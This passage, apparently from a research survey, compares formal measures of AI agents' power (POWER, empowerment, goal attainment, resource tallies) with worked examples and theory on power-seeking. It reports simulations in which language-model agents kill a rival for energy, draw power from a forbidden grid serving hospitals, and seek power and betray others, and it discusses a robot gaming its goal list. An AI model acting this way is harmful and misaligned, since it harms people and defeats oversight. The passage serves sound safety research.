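where the sum runs over all the possible goals g, and ζ (zeta) controls how much reliability matters. An agent that can attain any one of k goals for certain, with no delay, has log₂k bits of power.

Heitzig and Potham derived this form from a list of requirements, each of which rules out some alternatives.

| Requirement | What it settles |
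|---|---|
| Power depends continuously on the capabilities and rises with each one. The goals' names don't matter, nor do goals the agent can't reach. A goal on which two situations tie doesn't affect which ranks higher. | Power is an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal. |
| Moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power. | Each term rises faster than the capability itself. |
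| Discounting all capabilities by the same factor never changes a ranking. | Each term is the capability raised to a power ζ, with ζ above 1. |
| If two games are completely separate, the power in both together is the sum of the power in each. | The outer function is a logarithm. |

The last step works because the chance of attaining a pair of goals in separate games is the product of the chances of attaining each one. The sum over all pairs is therefore the product of the two games' sums, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

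The definition of C has less support. A similar list of requirements narrows it down only to a family of formulas, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest, calling the choice pragmatic. They also left ζ open and argued separately for ζ = 2. They compare an agent that can choose any of k outcomes for certain, which has log₂k bits, with one that ends up in a random outcome whatever it does. They regard these as mirror images, with all the power belonging to the agent in the first case and to nature in the second, so the second agent should have −log₂k bits, which requires ζ = 2.

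We can check the reliability requirement against POWER. In the table, the agent ends up permanently in one of several states, each end state is a separate goal, and delays don't matter. For POWER, we assume that rewards are independent and uniformly distributed.

| Situation | POWER | Empowerment (bits) | I, ζ = 1 (bits) | I, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of two certain end states | 0.667 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
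| Choice of two coin tosses, each between two end states of its own | 0.617 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Choice of three end states, with an 80% chance of hitting the target | 0.675 | 0.66 | 1.26 | 0.94 |
| One of four end states at random | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | −2.00 |
| One certain end state | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

POWER is lower for the coin tosses than for the two certain end states, as required, whereas empowerment and the version with ζ = 1 score the two cases equally. Setting ζ = 2 penalizes randomness too heavily. The coin tosses then score the same as a dead end, even though the agent still has a useful choice between them. A random outcome scores two bits below a dead end, when the agent has no choice in either case.

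With three end states, ζ = 2 is closer to POWER than empowerment is. It ranks three end states above two certain ones when the chance of hitting the target exceeds 0.82. The threshold is 0.78 for POWER and about 0.90 for empowerment.

### Why it is at least as large as empowerment

In every row of the table, the score with ζ = 1 is at least as large as empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that this holds whenever the agent makes a single choice, every outcome is a goal, and the agent is fully rational, meaning it always picks the action most likely to attain its goal.

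The proof starts with the agent's best chance of reaching each outcome. Adding up these chances gives a total Z, and the agent's power is log₂Z. Dividing each chance by Z gives a probability distribution q over outcomes. No action can give an outcome a higher probability than its best chance, which is Z times its probability under q. The KL divergence between any action's distribution over outcomes and q is therefore at most log₂Z.

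Mutual information equals the average KL divergence between each action's distribution of results and the average distribution. Replacing the average distribution with any other, such as q, never lowers the average divergence, so mutual information is at most log₂Z however the agent chooses its actions. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information, so it has the same upper bound.

In the earlier example of an agent with a safe and a risky action, the agent's best chance of reaching room 1 is 1/2 and its best chance of reaching room 2 is 1. Their sum, Z, is 1.5, so the agent has 0.585 bits of power, compared with 0.322 bits of empowerment. Z is also the sum of best probabilities that improved on a plain count of reachable states, so the same result connects that count to empowerment.

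For ζ above 1, the theorem replaces empowerment with a version that subtracts (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the action. For an agent that lands at random in one of four states, this version is −2 bits at ζ = 2, the same as the agent's power in the table. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold when the agent makes many choices in sequence.

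The inequality can also fail if the agent makes mistakes. Suppose each of two buttons leads reliably to its own outcome, but the agent presses the wrong one 30% of the time. Empowerment is still 1 bit, because it depends only on what the buttons do. The agent's capability is only 0.7 for each goal, so with ζ = 1 its power is log₂1.4, or 0.49 bits.

### Applying a human measure to an artificial agent

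Heitzig and Potham designed their measure for a robot that has no task of its own and tries to increase the long-term power of the humans around it, giving extra weight to those who have the least. To calculate a person's capability, the robot needs a model of how that person would act given each goal, including their habits, mistakes and expectations about others.

The assumed model of behavior strongly affects the power score. Suppose a person faces k options, each leading to a different goal, and picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how rational the person is. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, power peaks at 2.4 bits with about 19 options. With 100 options, it falls to 1.5 bits because the person often picks a wrong one. A robot that maximized empowerment would keep adding options past that point.

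For an artificial agent, the experimenter has to choose which policies replace the human model. Using the best policy for each goal makes the measure describe the agent's position, as POWER does. If the experimenter uses the agent's own policies instead, the measure also reflects what the agent has learned, like the variant of POWER that uses the best policy an agent knows about. This suits agents that accept goals as an input, but an agent trained for one task has no policy for the others, so the experimenter would have to train it further or use optimal policies. The experimenter also needs a model of any people in the environment, because their responses are now part of the world in which the agent acts.

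A robot that increases a person's measured power may gain even more power for itself. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, a robot does research and shares everything it finds, but only the robot understands some of the results. The person's score would not reveal this, so the experimenter has to calculate the robot's score separately. Setting ζ = 2 favors reliability, which is easier to defend when the aim is to give people dependable options than when it is to notice an agent gaining power. In the latter case, it could understate the danger from an agent with a moderate chance of success at a great many goals.

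The measure also counts the agent's current state. Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy at least one goal, which keeps the score from falling below zero. If the starting state is a goal, an agent about to choose between two end states it can reach with certainty scores close to log₂3 instead of log₂2 when γ is near 1. POWER avoids this by subtracting the reward for the current state. An experimenter can avoid it here by leaving out goals the agent has already attained.

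### Revealing a goal without attaining it

Calculating capabilities requires knowing what the agent would do for each goal. It would be easier to give the agent different goals and observe whether its behavior depends on them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure this dependence as goal revelation, the mutual information between the agent's goal and its trajectory (the sequence of states it passes through). They ask how goal revelation relates to empowerment and goal attainment.

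Suppose a person has one of two goals, each equally likely. The controls deliver the intended result 90% of the time and otherwise produce a failure that looks the same for both goals. An observer learns the goal in 90% of runs and nothing in the rest, so revelation is 0.9 bits. Then somebody swaps the wires without the person knowing, and the person keeps pressing the same buttons. Each goal now leads to the result the other used to produce. The observer can still identify the goal in 90% of runs by reading the results the other way round, so revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person's chance of success has fallen from 90% to zero.

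The same argument works for any number of goals and any rearrangement that leaves no goal in its place, provided that, before the rearrangement, pursuing one goal never brought about another. With perfect controls, the person's behavior would reveal the goal completely, yet they would never attain it. No statistic that stays the same when we relabel the goals can guarantee that the person succeeds.

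The argument depends on the person not adapting. Someone who learned about the swap would press the other button and succeed 90% of the time again. POWER assumes optimal policies, so the swap wouldn't change it. Relabeling is also harmless when an agent invents its own skills, because their numbering is arbitrary, but it matters when the labels are goals that somebody wants to achieve.

Revelation does fit between attainment and empowerment in a chain of inequalities:

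floor from attainment ≤ revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

The floor comes from a guessing argument. If the agent usually attains its goal and no trajectory satisfies two goals, an observer can guess the goal by checking which one was attained. The trajectory must therefore carry at least a certain amount of information about the goal. In the example, this floor is 0.53 bits before the swap and zero after it. The floor rises with the power measure I, so when I is high enough, the trajectory must reveal something about the goal.

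Directed information measures how much the agent's actions influence later states when the agent can react to what has happened so far. It is at least as large as revelation because the goal can affect the world only through the agent's actions. Empowerment here is the largest directed information that any way of acting could produce, so the directed information from the agent's actual behavior can't exceed it.

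Empowerment can be high when revelation is zero. In one of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' examples, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act, and a robot decides which controls work. The robot can enable seven switches that don't affect any goal. At each step, the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8³ = 512 trajectories and 9 bits of empowerment, but no goal is attainable. If the robot instead enables the controls that lead to the goals, there are only 13 trajectories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized empowerment would therefore choose the seven switches, even though the other controls would let the person attain any of the four goals with certainty.

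Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested ordinary cases by generating 1,000 random one-step worlds with 50 states each. In each world, an agent had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and all five outcomes were goals. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The power measure with ζ = 1 averaged 1.228 bits, which fits the proof that it is at least as large as empowerment.

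The quantities rose and fell together, but which of a world's 50 states scored highest often depended on the quantity used. The same state had the highest empowerment and the highest revelation in 57.8% of worlds, and the highest revelation and the highest floor in 41.8%. The differences were usually small. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for revelation. Agreement was also more likely in these worlds because they had no useless switches or swapped wires.

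The initial uncertainty about the goal was 2.32 bits, and 1.69 bits of it remained because different behaviors could produce the same outcome. Another 0.14 bits remained because two goals had the same best action, which happened in about a third of the states. An experimenter who sees an agent act the same way under two goals therefore can't conclude that it is ignoring its goal.

For experiments with logged behavior, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another lower bound that allows goals to overlap. It needs only the rate at which the agent satisfies its assigned goal and the rate at which its trajectories satisfy a randomly chosen goal. Suppose there are ten goals, the agent satisfies its assigned goal in 80% of runs, and each run satisfies two goals on average. A run therefore satisfies a randomly chosen goal 20% of the time, and revelation is at least 1.2 bits. If the agent never satisfied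 its assigned goal, the bound would still be 0.32 bits, because avoiding a goal also reveals information about it. Reporting the two rates shows whether the agent succeeds more often than chance.

### Choosing the goals

Measures based on attainment avoid the problem with swapped wires, but their results depend on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that a list can be skewed if it splits some goals into many more variants than others, or if some goals are much broader than others. For instance, if each of the lamp's ten colors in the earlier example is a separate goal, the closed room with the lamp scores 3.3 bits and the hall with three rooms scores 1.6.

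A system that maximizes the score can exploit such imbalances. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a robot can game the choice of goals. Heitzig and Potham raise the related worry that training could produce convenient but inaccurate goal lists and world models, and so encourage wishful thinking about how much power people have. A robot could then score well without helping anyone, by coming to believe that people already attain most of the listed goals.

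As a fix, Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the goals automatically by making every state a goal. This also saves computation in worlds where paths branch but never rejoin and where people pursue a distant state one step at a time. In those worlds, a state's score can be computed directly from the scores of the states that come next, without a separate calculation for each goal.

But this makes the choice of goals depend on how states are described, and the 2025 version rejected single-state goals partly because they work poorly when the world model becomes more detailed. Suppose an agent can choose between two rooms, each containing a coin that lands at random. If the model records only the room, the agent has 1 bit of power. If the model also records how the coin lands, there are four end states, and the agent's situation matches the coin tosses in the earlier table. With ζ = 2, its power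 falls to zero, although nothing in the world has changed. POWER with independent rewards also falls, from 0.667 to 0.617. With ζ = 1, the score stays at 1 bit, but adding a detail that the agent can control, such as the lamp's color, would still raise it.

An experimenter can prevent the agent from manipulating the list of goals by fixing the goals and the description of states before training, and by keeping the score out of the agent's reward. The list may still be skewed, so the experimenter can recalculate the scores after merging near-duplicate goals, or after drawing a fresh set, to see whether a ranking depends on how someone divided up the goals.

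## When does a tally of resources stand in for power?

An experimenter can score an agent by its money, energy or tools without choosing any goals, modeling the world or computing plans. The score comes straight from an inventory or an account balance, and anyone can understand it. But it is difficult to explain why an agent with 50 coins should be better able to achieve its goals than an agent with 5.

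### Ten coins and a key

Suppose an agent in a hall must settle in one of the rooms it can enter. One room is open, another is behind a tollgate that costs five coins to pass, and eight more rooms are in a wing behind a locked door. Each room's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, coins bring no reward, and delays don't matter. An agent that can choose among k rooms then has a POWER of k/(k + 1).

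| Holdings | Items held | Rooms available | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 5 coins | 5 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 15 coins | 15 | 2 | 0.667 |
| A key | 1 | 9 | 0.900 |
| 5 coins and a key | 6 | 10 | 0.909 |

For an agent with five coins, ten more coins triple the tally of items but add no POWER. A key raises the tally by one and POWER by 0.242. An agent with 15 coins therefore has a far higher tally than an agent with only a key, but less POWER.

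The extra coins become valuable if somebody in the hall sells copies of the key for ten coins. An agent with 15 coins can then buy a copy, pay the toll with the rest and choose among all ten rooms. Its POWER is now 0.909, although its inventory is the same as before. The coins' value depends on what the agent can exchange them for, which an inventory doesn't record.

### When more can't hurt

Extra resources can't lower an agent's attainable value for any goal if everything it could do without them remains possible, at the same cost and with the same results. The agent can ignore the extras and follow its old plan. This condition is Tarsney's inclusion relation applied to holdings. When it holds, POWER never falls as the tally rises, though it may stay the same, as it does between 5 and 15 coins.

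Upkeep can break the condition. If carrying the coins doubles the walk to a room from five steps to ten, that room is worth 41% less to an agent with γ = 0.9. An agent that can drop the coins for free avoids this loss, so upkeep matters mainly for things that are hard to get rid of, such as a building on a long lease.

Gathering also takes time. Suppose the key is four steps away and γ = 0.9, so that the trip multiplies the value of everything after it by 0.656. Ignoring any reward on the way, an empty-handed agent that fetches the key whatever its goal has an expected value of 0.590, compared with 0.500 if it settles at once. For an agent that already has five coins, the same trip lowers the expected value from 0.667 to 0.596, even though both agents have more POWER once they hold the key.

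A larger tally may not mean more power, because other agents may respond to what an agent holds by robbing it or arming themselves. A resource can also reach the point where more of it is useless, or it may never have had a use. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an agent that had learned to open chests with keys. In worlds with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests, so counting its keys would have made it seem to be gaining power.

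### What theory supports

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a formal model of why agents gather resources. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each with a state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each one. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Unassigned resources carry over to the next step. The agent follows a feasible plan with the highest total utility, summed over the regions' final states.

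They then consider a region the agent doesn't care about, where its utility is the same in every state. They call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and produces something new at least once. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. The formal definition is stricter, because every action in the plan has to immediately return what it used. They prove that an agent producing nothing in the region it doesn't care about will do no worse if it adds a cheap lunch there that uses only spare resources. The agent does better if the new resources make a better plan possible somewhere else.

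Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such agents tend to seize all available resources. They trade only as long as trade gains them more than taking things by force. They spare a region with humans in it only if they care about the state of that region, and even then it isn't necessarily safe.

The model is built to meet the condition that extra resources do no harm. Spare resources need no upkeep, and nobody can take them away. The agent acts in all regions at once, so gathering resources in one doesn't delay work in another. Tarsney objects that results that depend on such substantial assumptions about the environment give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also challenges both this model and the one by Turner and colleagues.

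Even if we accept the model, it doesn't justify a tally. Holdings in the model are sets of items, and the argument that resources never hurt applies only when one set contains the other. It therefore ranks 15 coins at least as high as five of those coins, but it doesn't rank 15 coins against a key. A tally does, because it counts every item equally.

Tarsney calls the link between resources and power "a bit more tenuous" than for survival or information, because it depends on resources helping with every goal. For example, five coins in the hall don't help an agent that wants the free room.

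An agent can also have power without holding any resources. In another of Tarsney's examples, a group of friends orders a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but each is so deferential that any one of them could get a different pizza just by suggesting it. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the order, but that power would not appear in a tally of resources.

Turner and colleagues' conjecture about accumulating resources covers only far-sighted agents, with γ close to 1. They expect the accumulation to come at the expense of everyone else, but say they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers others.

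In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad reconstructs an argument that might connect this conjecture to their theorems about keeping options open. Resources let an agent pursue more options, and taking them from humans prevents humans from closing options off. Drawing on work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad replies that disempowering humans may itself remove options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with, and that an agent that prefers to keep its options open need not want to make them as secure as possible. Thorstad adds that money helps with many goals, yet most people wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things too. These are good reasons not to predict hoarding from the theorems, but an agent that does hoard may still have gained power, depending on what it can do with its resources.

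### Energy in simulated worlds

Several recent simulations of language-model agents track energy or cash. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid modeled on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for resources. Moving used two units of energy, staying put used one, and an agent died when it ran out. Depending on the experiment, agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The basic prompts described the world and the available actions but gave the agents no goal.

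Masumori and Ikegami tested single agents with two descriptions of their surroundings: coordinates and a map drawn in text characters. Agents gathered two to three times as much energy with coordinates as with the map, and GPT-4.1 gathered nearly 3,000 units in 200 steps with coordinates. The agents could take the same actions in both cases, so standard POWER would have been the same. They gathered more energy with coordinates because the models could read their surroundings better in that format.

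A tally can also fall when an agent uses its resources. When GPT-4o-mini agents could reproduce without limit, most did so near the minimum of 150 energy units, while some built up larger reserves first. Ranking the agents by energy would put those with large reserves above those that had just reproduced, even though the new parents had used their energy to create another agent. Whether the offspring adds to the parent's power depends on how much influence the parent has over it.

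In a later experiment, agents could reproduce only while the population was below 60. Once the population reached this limit and the agents had plenty of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled near the food, whereas GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Energy balances alone would not have shown this difference, and they would have kept rising after the agents could no longer use the energy to reproduce.

To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3%. When the researchers presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%. All the rates are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only about six trials per condition, so the differences between models are rough estimates. A successful attack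 killed the other agent and roughly doubled the attacker's energy. A resource tally would include the energy gained but not the loss of the only other agent that could have helped.

In another test, agents were told to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o complied in every run when the path was safe, but in only a third of runs when the path crossed lethal poison. An agent that stays alive without the treasure can do more than one that dies on the way to it, but the refusals would look like a loss of power if power were measured by counting treasure.

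Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, built a world in which it is clear how much electric power an agent needs to survive. Four copies of the same model had to last 13 turns, and each used one unit of power per turn. The agents could draw on a shared battery, transfer power to one another, or take ten units at a time from a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The prompt included a warning that using the grid was forbidden because it harmed people. In the scarcest of three conditions, everyone could survive if each agent drew 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two, the agents started with enough.

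Across 11 models, agents almost never transferred power to each other. Some models rarely or never used the grid, while others used it up to 36 times in one simulation, even when they had plenty. Those 36 uses supply 360 units, but four agents need only about 52 to last 13 turns. An agent could use the surplus only to help others survive, so if it never gives any away, the extra units only increase its tally.

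Mohammadi and Yavari also report a "Greed Index", which compares the total power the group acquired with the minimum it needed for everyone to survive. Unlike a raw total, the index shows how far the group exceeded its needs, but it doesn't show who holds the power or where it came from. In the scarcest condition, four fair draws of 2.5 units add up to the same total as one agent taking ten units from the grid. An experimenter needs a separate count of grid use, which Mohammadi and Yavari also kept, to tell these cases apart.

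They contrast their single forbidden act with the more complex social violations in MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 game benchmark. A tally of resources would not record a lie or a broken promise unless it changed somebody's inventory.

### Surplus and rivals

An experimenter could try to separate power-seeking from survival by counting only what an agent gathers beyond its needs. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a related idea in a simulated town of 25 residents, all run by GPT-4o. Each resident started with roughly 7 to 9 units of cash, spent about one a day to stay alive, and earned an equal share of the output of the factory where it worked. Residents could also give cash away, pay to raise a new resident, attack each other or try to take over another factory. Zhang and colleagues used prompts to change the residents' values, for example by telling them to pursue or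 reject power.

GPT-5 read the logs three days at a time and scored residents' actions rather than their account balances. It counted actions aimed mainly at gaining control, influence or more resources than short-term survival required. An attack by a resident that was already secure counted as power-seeking, while an attack to avoid starvation counted as self-preservation, so two residents could steal the same amount and receive different labels. Residents instructed to value power showed the largest increases in power-seeking and betrayal.

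This score depends on GPT-5's judgment of what an agent was trying to do. Zhang and colleagues checked 30 of the three-day windows by hand and found no errors, but they warn that GPT-5 may share biases with the agents it labels. The score measures how often agents sought power, not how much they had.

Cash balances would have been a poor measure of that too, because a resident's balance can fall when its prospects may be improving. A resident that helps pay for a successful takeover ends the day with less cash, but its factory gains the other factory's capacity. A resident that pays to raise a newcomer gives up cash in return for a share of the newcomer's future wages.

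The value of cash also depended on what everyone else had. The chance that an attack succeeded was a logistic function of the difference in cash between attacker and target. It was 50% when they had equal cash, 73% if the attacker had one unit more, and 99.3% if the attacker had five units more. A sixth unit added only 0.4 percentage points. If every resident gained ten units, all the tallies would rise but nobody's chance of winning a fight would change.

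More cash could even make a resident a more attractive target, because a successful attacker took everything the target had. An attacker with 8 units would take 3.9 units on average from a target with 4, and 5.3 from a target with 6. If attackers chose targets by expected gain, the two extra units would put their owner in more danger. But in one log that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, an attacker picked a resident because it was low on cash, so a larger balance may have offered some protection. An experimenter would need to know how rivals choose targets before treating extra cash as extra power.

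### Weighting unlike resources

To combine coins and keys in one score, an experimenter has to decide how much each is worth. A natural weight is the resource's marginal effect on attainable value. The experimenter calculates how well the agent could do at each goal with its current holdings h, adds one unit of resource j, and calculates again. Averaged over goals and normalized, the difference is

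wⱼ(h) = POWER(s, h + one unit of j) − POWER(s, h).

In the hall, an agent with five coins has a weight of 0 for another coin and 0.242 for the key. For an agent with four coins, the weights are 0.167 and 0.400, because its next coin pays the toll. For an agent with no coins, the next coin has a weight of 0, although five coins together have a weight of 0.167. The experimenter therefore has to choose units large enough to make a difference.

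Adding the weights can also give the wrong total. For an agent that starts with nothing, five coins alone raise POWER by 0.167 and the key alone raises it by 0.400, for a sum of 0.567. Together they raise it by only 0.409, because a tenth room adds little for an agent that already has nine. Resources can instead be worth more together than apart. If the only locked door needed both a key and a coin, and the coin had no other use, neither would be worth anything alone.

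One solution is to average each resource's contribution over every order in which the agent could have acquired the resources. Economists call this average the Shapley value. Five coins add 0.167 if they come before the key and 0.009 if they come after it, for an average of 0.088. The key's average is 0.321, and the two averages add up to the correct total of 0.409.

The weights also depend on the assumed goals, since neither the coins nor the key helps an agent that only ever wants the free room. An experimenter could use market prices instead of choosing goals, but prices reflect what other buyers want and can pay. Things nobody sells, such as the key in the original version of the hall, also have no market price.

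Calculating marginal weights requires the same world model and planning that make POWER computationally demanding. The experimenter saves work only by reusing the weights while circumstances stay similar. In Zhang and colleagues' town, they may not have stayed similar for long, because balances changed every day and a unit of cash improved a resident's chances against an equally rich rival about 55 times as much as against one five units poorer.

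## Do the measures rank the same situations alike?

To compare the measures directly, we can apply all of them to the same few situations. In this example, an agent makes one move, ends up in one of six numbered rooms and stays there. Each room's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution on 0 to 1, and γ is close to 1. The agent starts in one of five situations:

- **A:** Three reliable doors lead to rooms 1, 2 and 3.
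- **B:** Two reliable doors lead to rooms 1 and 2.
- **C:** Three unreliable doors lead to rooms 1, 2 and 3. Each takes the agent to its own room with probability 0.84 and to each of the other two with probability 0.08.
- **D:** A lift takes the agent to one of the six rooms at random, whatever it does.
- **E:** The agent is in a vault with ten coins, which can't buy anything, and a single exit to room 1.

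| Situation | POWER | Empowerment (bits) | Reachable rooms | Goal attainment, ζ = 2 (bits) | Resource tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.750 | 1.585 | 3 | 1.585 | 0 |
| B | 0.667 | 1.000 | 2 | 1.000 | 0 |
| C | 0.690 | 0.791 | 3 | 1.082 | 0 |
| D | 0.500 | 0 | 6 | −2.585 | 0 |
| E | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

POWER ranks A first, then C, then B, with D and E tied for last. No other column gives exactly this order.

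### Where the numbers come from

POWER leaves out the reward for the starting state, and the agent receives the same reward on every later step, so these values hold at any discount factor. In A, the agent picks the best of three rooms, which gives 3/4. In B, it picks the better of two, which gives 2/3. In D and E it has no choice, so its expected reward is the average, 1/2.

In C, the door to room 1 has an expected reward of 0.84R₁ + 0.08R₂ + 0.08R₃, which equals 0.08(R₁ + R₂ + R₃) + 0.76R₁. The first term is the same for every door, so the agent should choose the door whose own room has the highest reward. The three rewards add up to 1.5 on average and the largest averages 0.75, so POWER is 0.08 × 1.5 + 0.76 × 0.75 = 0.690.

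Empowerment is log₂3 bits in A and log₂2 bits in B because the doors are reliable. In C, the best distribution picks each door equally often, by symmetry, so the three rooms are equally likely and the final room has an entropy of log₂3, or 1.585 bits. Once we know the door, the remaining uncertainty is −0.84 log₂0.84 − 2 × 0.08 log₂0.08 = 0.794 bits, so empowerment is 1.585 − 0.794 = 0.791 bits. Empowerment is zero in D and E because the agent's action carries no information about where the agent ends up.

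The count includes every room the agent has some chance of entering. For goal attainment, we treat each room as a separate goal, square the agent's best chance of reaching each one, and add the squares. The score is the base-2 logarithm of that sum, which is 3 in A, 2 in B, 3 × 0.84² = 2.117 in C, 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6 in D and 1 in E.

The score in D is negative because only the six rooms are goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026) require that the starting state also satisfy a goal. This raises each sum by 1, so the scores for A to E become 2, 1.585, 1.640, 0.222 and 1, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

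### Which pairs change places

Nine of the ten pairs of situations have different POWER. The table shows how the other measures rank those nine.

| Measure | Same order as POWER | Opposite order | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal attainment, ζ = 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Reachable rooms | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Resource tally | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Empowerment ranks B above C, the opposite of POWER's order. The misses in C halve empowerment from the 1.585 bits that three reliable doors would provide, but they lower POWER only from 0.750 to 0.690. In the published example of Ji and colleagues, the unreliable doors miss slightly more often, and POWER with uniform rewards also favors the pair of reliable doors.

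B is better than C for about 70% of reward functions, because an agent in B can always reach the best room when that is room 1 or room 2. C is better for the remaining 30%, which includes nearly all the cases in which room 3 is best. But C is better by 0.21 on average in those cases, while B is better by only 0.06 on average in the others. POWER averages over all the reward functions, so it ranks C higher.

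D ranks first by number of reachable rooms, although an agent in the lift controls nothing. A probability threshold of 0.5 would correct this, but a threshold of 0.9 would also give C a score of 0, below the vault.

The resource tally ranks E first and all the other situations equal. An experimenter who knew only the tally would conclude that only the agent in the vault had any power.

Goal attainment with ζ = 2 agrees with POWER on B and C, but this depends on the door probabilities and the exponent. If each door in C led to its own room with probability 0.80 instead of 0.84, goal attainment would favor B, while POWER would still favor C. With the original probability, goal attainment also favors B for any exponent above about 2.33. Heitzig and Potham's requirements allow any exponent above 1, so they permit either ranking of B and C.

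The measure also separates D from E, which have equal POWER. Squaring penalizes the randomness of the lift, even though an agent has no more choice in the vault than in the lift.

### When the measures have to agree

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies how people can lose control to an AI that only gives advice, and offers a general test for when measures of power must agree. Like Tarsney's inclusion relation, the test compares the sets of futures that an agent can bring about in two situations. If the set for one situation contains the set for the other, any measure that never falls when the set grows must rank the first situation at least as high as the second.

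In the example, a future is a lottery over rooms. A contains B, because an agent with three reliable doors can ignore one. A also contains C, because the agent can imitate an unreliable door by picking among its doors at random, with probabilities 0.84, 0.08 and 0.08. Both A and B contain E, because each has a reliable door to room 1.

The other six pairs are incomparable, meaning that neither set contains the other. B is better than C for an agent that wants only room 1, but worse for one that wants only room 3. An agent in C also can't be sure of reaching room 1, as one in the vault can, so C and E are incomparable even though their POWER differs by 0.19. D is incomparable with all the others because only the lift reaches rooms 4 to 6. If the lift served only rooms 1 to 3, an agent in A or C could imitate it by picking a door at random, and the room count would rank D no higher than either.

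Empowerment reverses only B and C, and the room count reverses only D with each of A, B and C. All of these pairs are incomparable. The tally reverses E with both A and B, even though A and B contain everything the vault offers. This is possible because the tally isn't determined by what the agent can bring about. We can therefore use Oberman's test to identify the tally as an unreliable measure of power in this example without assuming any distribution of goals.

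Ranking an incomparable pair requires a further assumption. Oberman compares someone who is wealthy but housebound with someone who is poor but mobile, each of whom has an advantage the other lacks. POWER ranks such pairs by averaging over a reward distribution, which Oberman considers a weakness. Oberman also objects that POWER mixes control with luck, since a state can have high POWER because good things happen there whatever the agent does.

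Option value removes the luck in this example. It equals POWER minus 1/2 in all five situations, so the ranking doesn't change, but the agents with no choice now score zero.

### What sampling does to attainable utility

The results for attainable utility depend on which goals the experimenter picks. The table shows the agent's best chance of reaching various rooms.

| Goal | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
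| Reach room 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.840 | 0.167 | 1 |
| Reach room 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.840 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Reach room 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Average over all six rooms | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.420 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

When the only goal is to reach room 1, A, B and the vault tie. When the goal is room 3, B scores below the lift, and when it is room 6, the lift scores highest. Averaging the scores over all six rooms gives the same order as POWER, including the tie between D and E. The goal-attainment measure with ζ = 1 also gives this order here, because the sum inside it is six times the average.

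An experimenter who samples random reward functions instead has to draw enough of them to separate the situations. The largest of k uniform draws has a variance of k/((k + 1)²(k + 2)), which is 3/80 for A and 1/18 for B. With n independent samples for each situation, the standard error of the difference is √((3/80 + 1/18)/n). The true difference is 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12. For it to equal two standard errors,

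n = 4 × (3/80 + 1/18)/(1/12)² = 53.6,

so the experimenter needs about 54 reward functions per situation.

With 54 samples, the experiment would rank A and B in the wrong order only about 2% of the time. But the measured difference would exceed two standard errors in about half of such experiments, because it is as likely to fall below its true value as above it. The experiment would need about 108 samples per situation for the difference to exceed two standard errors 80% of the time.

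If the experimenter scores both situations on the same reward functions, 16 functions are enough for the true difference to reach two standard errors, because the two scores then differ only when room 3 is the best of the three rooms.

Separating B from C is harder because their POWER differs by only 0.023. By the same calculation, it takes about 650 independent samples for each situation, or 176 samples if both situations share them. An experiment with 30 random goals could therefore easily rank B above C through sampling error alone. This would look like the reversal that empowerment produces, which has a different cause.

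These figures depend on knowing the variances, but Hoeffding's inequality needs only the range of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that an average of n samples is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). By this bound, about 1,060 samples are enough to keep an estimate within half the gap between A and B with 95% probability. The bound is very cautious because it also covers distributions much more spread out than these.

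### Features that make the measures agree

The measures rank situations alike when the situations differ only in how many reliable, permanent rooms the agent can choose among, and all the rooms have the same reward distribution. POWER, empowerment, goal attainment and the count of reachable states all rise with the number of rooms. The resource tally also rises if each extra room requires one more key and the agent holds nothing else.

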